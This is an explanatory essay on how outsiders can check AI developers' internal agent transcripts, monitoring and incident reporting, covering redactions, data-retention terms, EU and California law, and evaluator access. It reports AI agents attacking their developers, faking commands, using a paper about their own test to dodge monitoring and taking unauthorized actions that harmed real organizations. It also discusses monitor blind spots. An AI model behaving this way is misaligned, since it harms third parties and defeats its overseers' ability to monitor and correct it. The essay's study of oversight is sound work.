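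Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on non-public evidence to conclude that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rejected the argument, finding that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

### Reasons to look, and reasons not to

Developers have good reasons to read their transcripts closely. Their agents work on the developers' own computers, alongside their code and unreleased models, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI too. Catching bad behavior early in training also costs less than retraining a finished model.

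An outside reader gives developers another reason to search their own records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. METR's involvement therefore helped to expose an incident that METR itself did not find. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts only after that discovery. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude read those and found no other case as serious.

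Much of the harm falls on other people, however, which weakens the developer's incentive to look. Suppose better monitoring costs $1 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious incident by 10 percentage points. If an incident would cost the developer $5 million and everyone else $45 million, the monitoring would save society as a whole $5 million a year on average, but the developer would save only $500,000 and so would lose money by paying for it.

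Finding problems can also slow a developer down. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the summer's incidents. A developer that looks harder for problems may also appear less safe. Imagine that one company has 100 incidents and catches 90 percent of them, while another has 300 and catches 10 percent. The first reports 90 incidents and the second reports 30, so the public would think the second company is safer.

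A developer also gets to interpret its records first. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including one about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said that the company's incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better. Members of Congress did not have the transcripts, so they could not have checked the claim when they received it.

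### Why developers keep evidence secret

Anthropic described its redactions in METR's study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said the redacted details were commercially sensitive. Withholding them serves Anthropic's business, but someone who fears a race between AI companies might also want them withheld.

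Cotra, who works at METR, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, partly because competitors would learn from it. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy those methods. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could also take part. Publication would also make the evaluators easier to judge, since a reader who sees only a verdict can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one.

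The two positions mostly concern different evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. Publishing a training method that saves months would help a competitor go faster, while publishing the share of planted sabotage that a monitor misses would mainly help a competitor build a better monitor. The hardest cases are those where the details would also help an agent. The agents in the July incident used a paper about their own test, so a published list of a monitor's blind spots could reach the agents that the monitor watches. A developer could give such a list to an evaluator and publish only the overall miss rate.

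### Customers' privacy and deletion terms

A developer chooses whether to keep its records from the public, but it may also have promised its customers not to keep or read their data. Under a "zero data retention" agreement, which AI companies offer to some business customers, the developer discards the customer's text soon after the model answers, unless, for example, the law requires keeping it. A monitor can still read the text as it passes through and block a dangerous request. But nobody can search discarded text months later, the way Anthropic searched its records and found a January incident in August. If the customer reaches the model through a cloud company, that company may hold the logs instead.

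European privacy law also limits what developers keep, since it forbids holding personal data for longer than its purpose requires. But courts can order developers to keep records longer. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and did not cover customers with zero-retention agreements. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A lawsuit can therefore give outsiders access to records that a developer would rather keep private, but only if those records still exist.

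These promises limit what a developer may show outsiders about its customers. They are a much weaker reason to withhold transcripts of training runs and evaluations, including the evaluation in which the July break-in began, because such transcripts usually contain no customer data.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the two most important laws are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Neither requires a developer to keep the transcripts of agents that write code for its own staff.

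The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to record events automatically. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to December 2027 for most of these uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

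Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, demand documents, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that exemption seems to cover the run that led to the Hugging Face attack.

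California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers more of a developer's internal activity but gives the state less to inspect. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law gives the state no right to see the transcripts behind those summaries. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

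Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The deadline runs from discovery, so a company that doesn't read its transcripts may have nothing to report. The definition is also narrow, and most of it requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count. It is debatable whether the July incident qualifies.

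Much of what outsiders can see also depends on what a company puts in its framework. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends this framework as necessary for flexibility.

### Ways to let outsiders in

Outsiders can check much more if they don't rely entirely on what a developer chooses to report. The table compares six forms of access.

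| Form of access | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and incident counts | Whether the figures agree with one another and with earlier ones | How many incidents the developer missed |
| The private version of a report | Whether the withheld evidence supports the public conclusion | Whether that evidence is typical of the records |
| Running the model | How it behaves in the outsider's own tests | How it behaves inside the company |
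| Inspection on site | Which runs have transcripts, and what staff did about alarms | That the company refused nothing important |
| Planted test cases | The monitor's hit rate on those kinds of misbehavior | The hit rate on kinds nobody planted |
| A third-party monitor | What happens in all the traffic it receives | That it receives all the traffic |

An outsider who runs a developer's model has records of those runs. In 9 of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 during its July hacking tests, the model's unauthorized actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute held the transcripts and disclosed the incidents on August 4, a week after testing ended, without having to wait for Anthropic's analysis, which came out in October.

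On-site inspection is the most direct way to check coverage. An inspector should choose runs from the company's records of computer use, because a sample drawn from the transcript archive would miss any runs left out of it. If all 300 runs in a random sample had complete transcripts, that would suggest, as with planted test cases, that fewer than about 1 percent of runs lack one. The developer could also publish a daily hash of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, to show that nobody has edited the archive since. A hash can't reveal entries that were false from the start, like the commands that agents faked in July.

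monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that evaluators working inside a company test specific claims about its monitors. They start with whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect an agent running without permission, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. METR has separately tried to defeat the internal monitoring systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

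Tests of this kind would also make incident counts more useful. In the earlier example, an evaluator who planted cases at both companies would measure hit rates of about 90 and 10 percent. Dividing the 90 and 30 reported incidents by those rates gives estimates of about 100 and 300 actual incidents, so the second company no longer looks safer.

A third-party monitor would read the traffic continuously, while an inspector sees only a sample. If the monitor ran on another company's model, it would be less likely to share the agent's blind spots. But customers would have to allow the monitoring, and the monitor might create another copy of the records that someone could steal.

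Several developers can also open their records to the same evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report says that no further redactions were important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. Having one group examine all the companies makes them easier for readers to compare, though each company can still hold back its most awkward details.

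春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Amodei had earlier compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses. Its access also depends on Anthropic's permission, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order Anthropic to pause a run. This lack of authority is the hardest objection to answer, because more staff and stricter conflict-of-interest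 rules would not fix it. Even legal authority does not guarantee a quick response, since TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored for years while its regulators complained.
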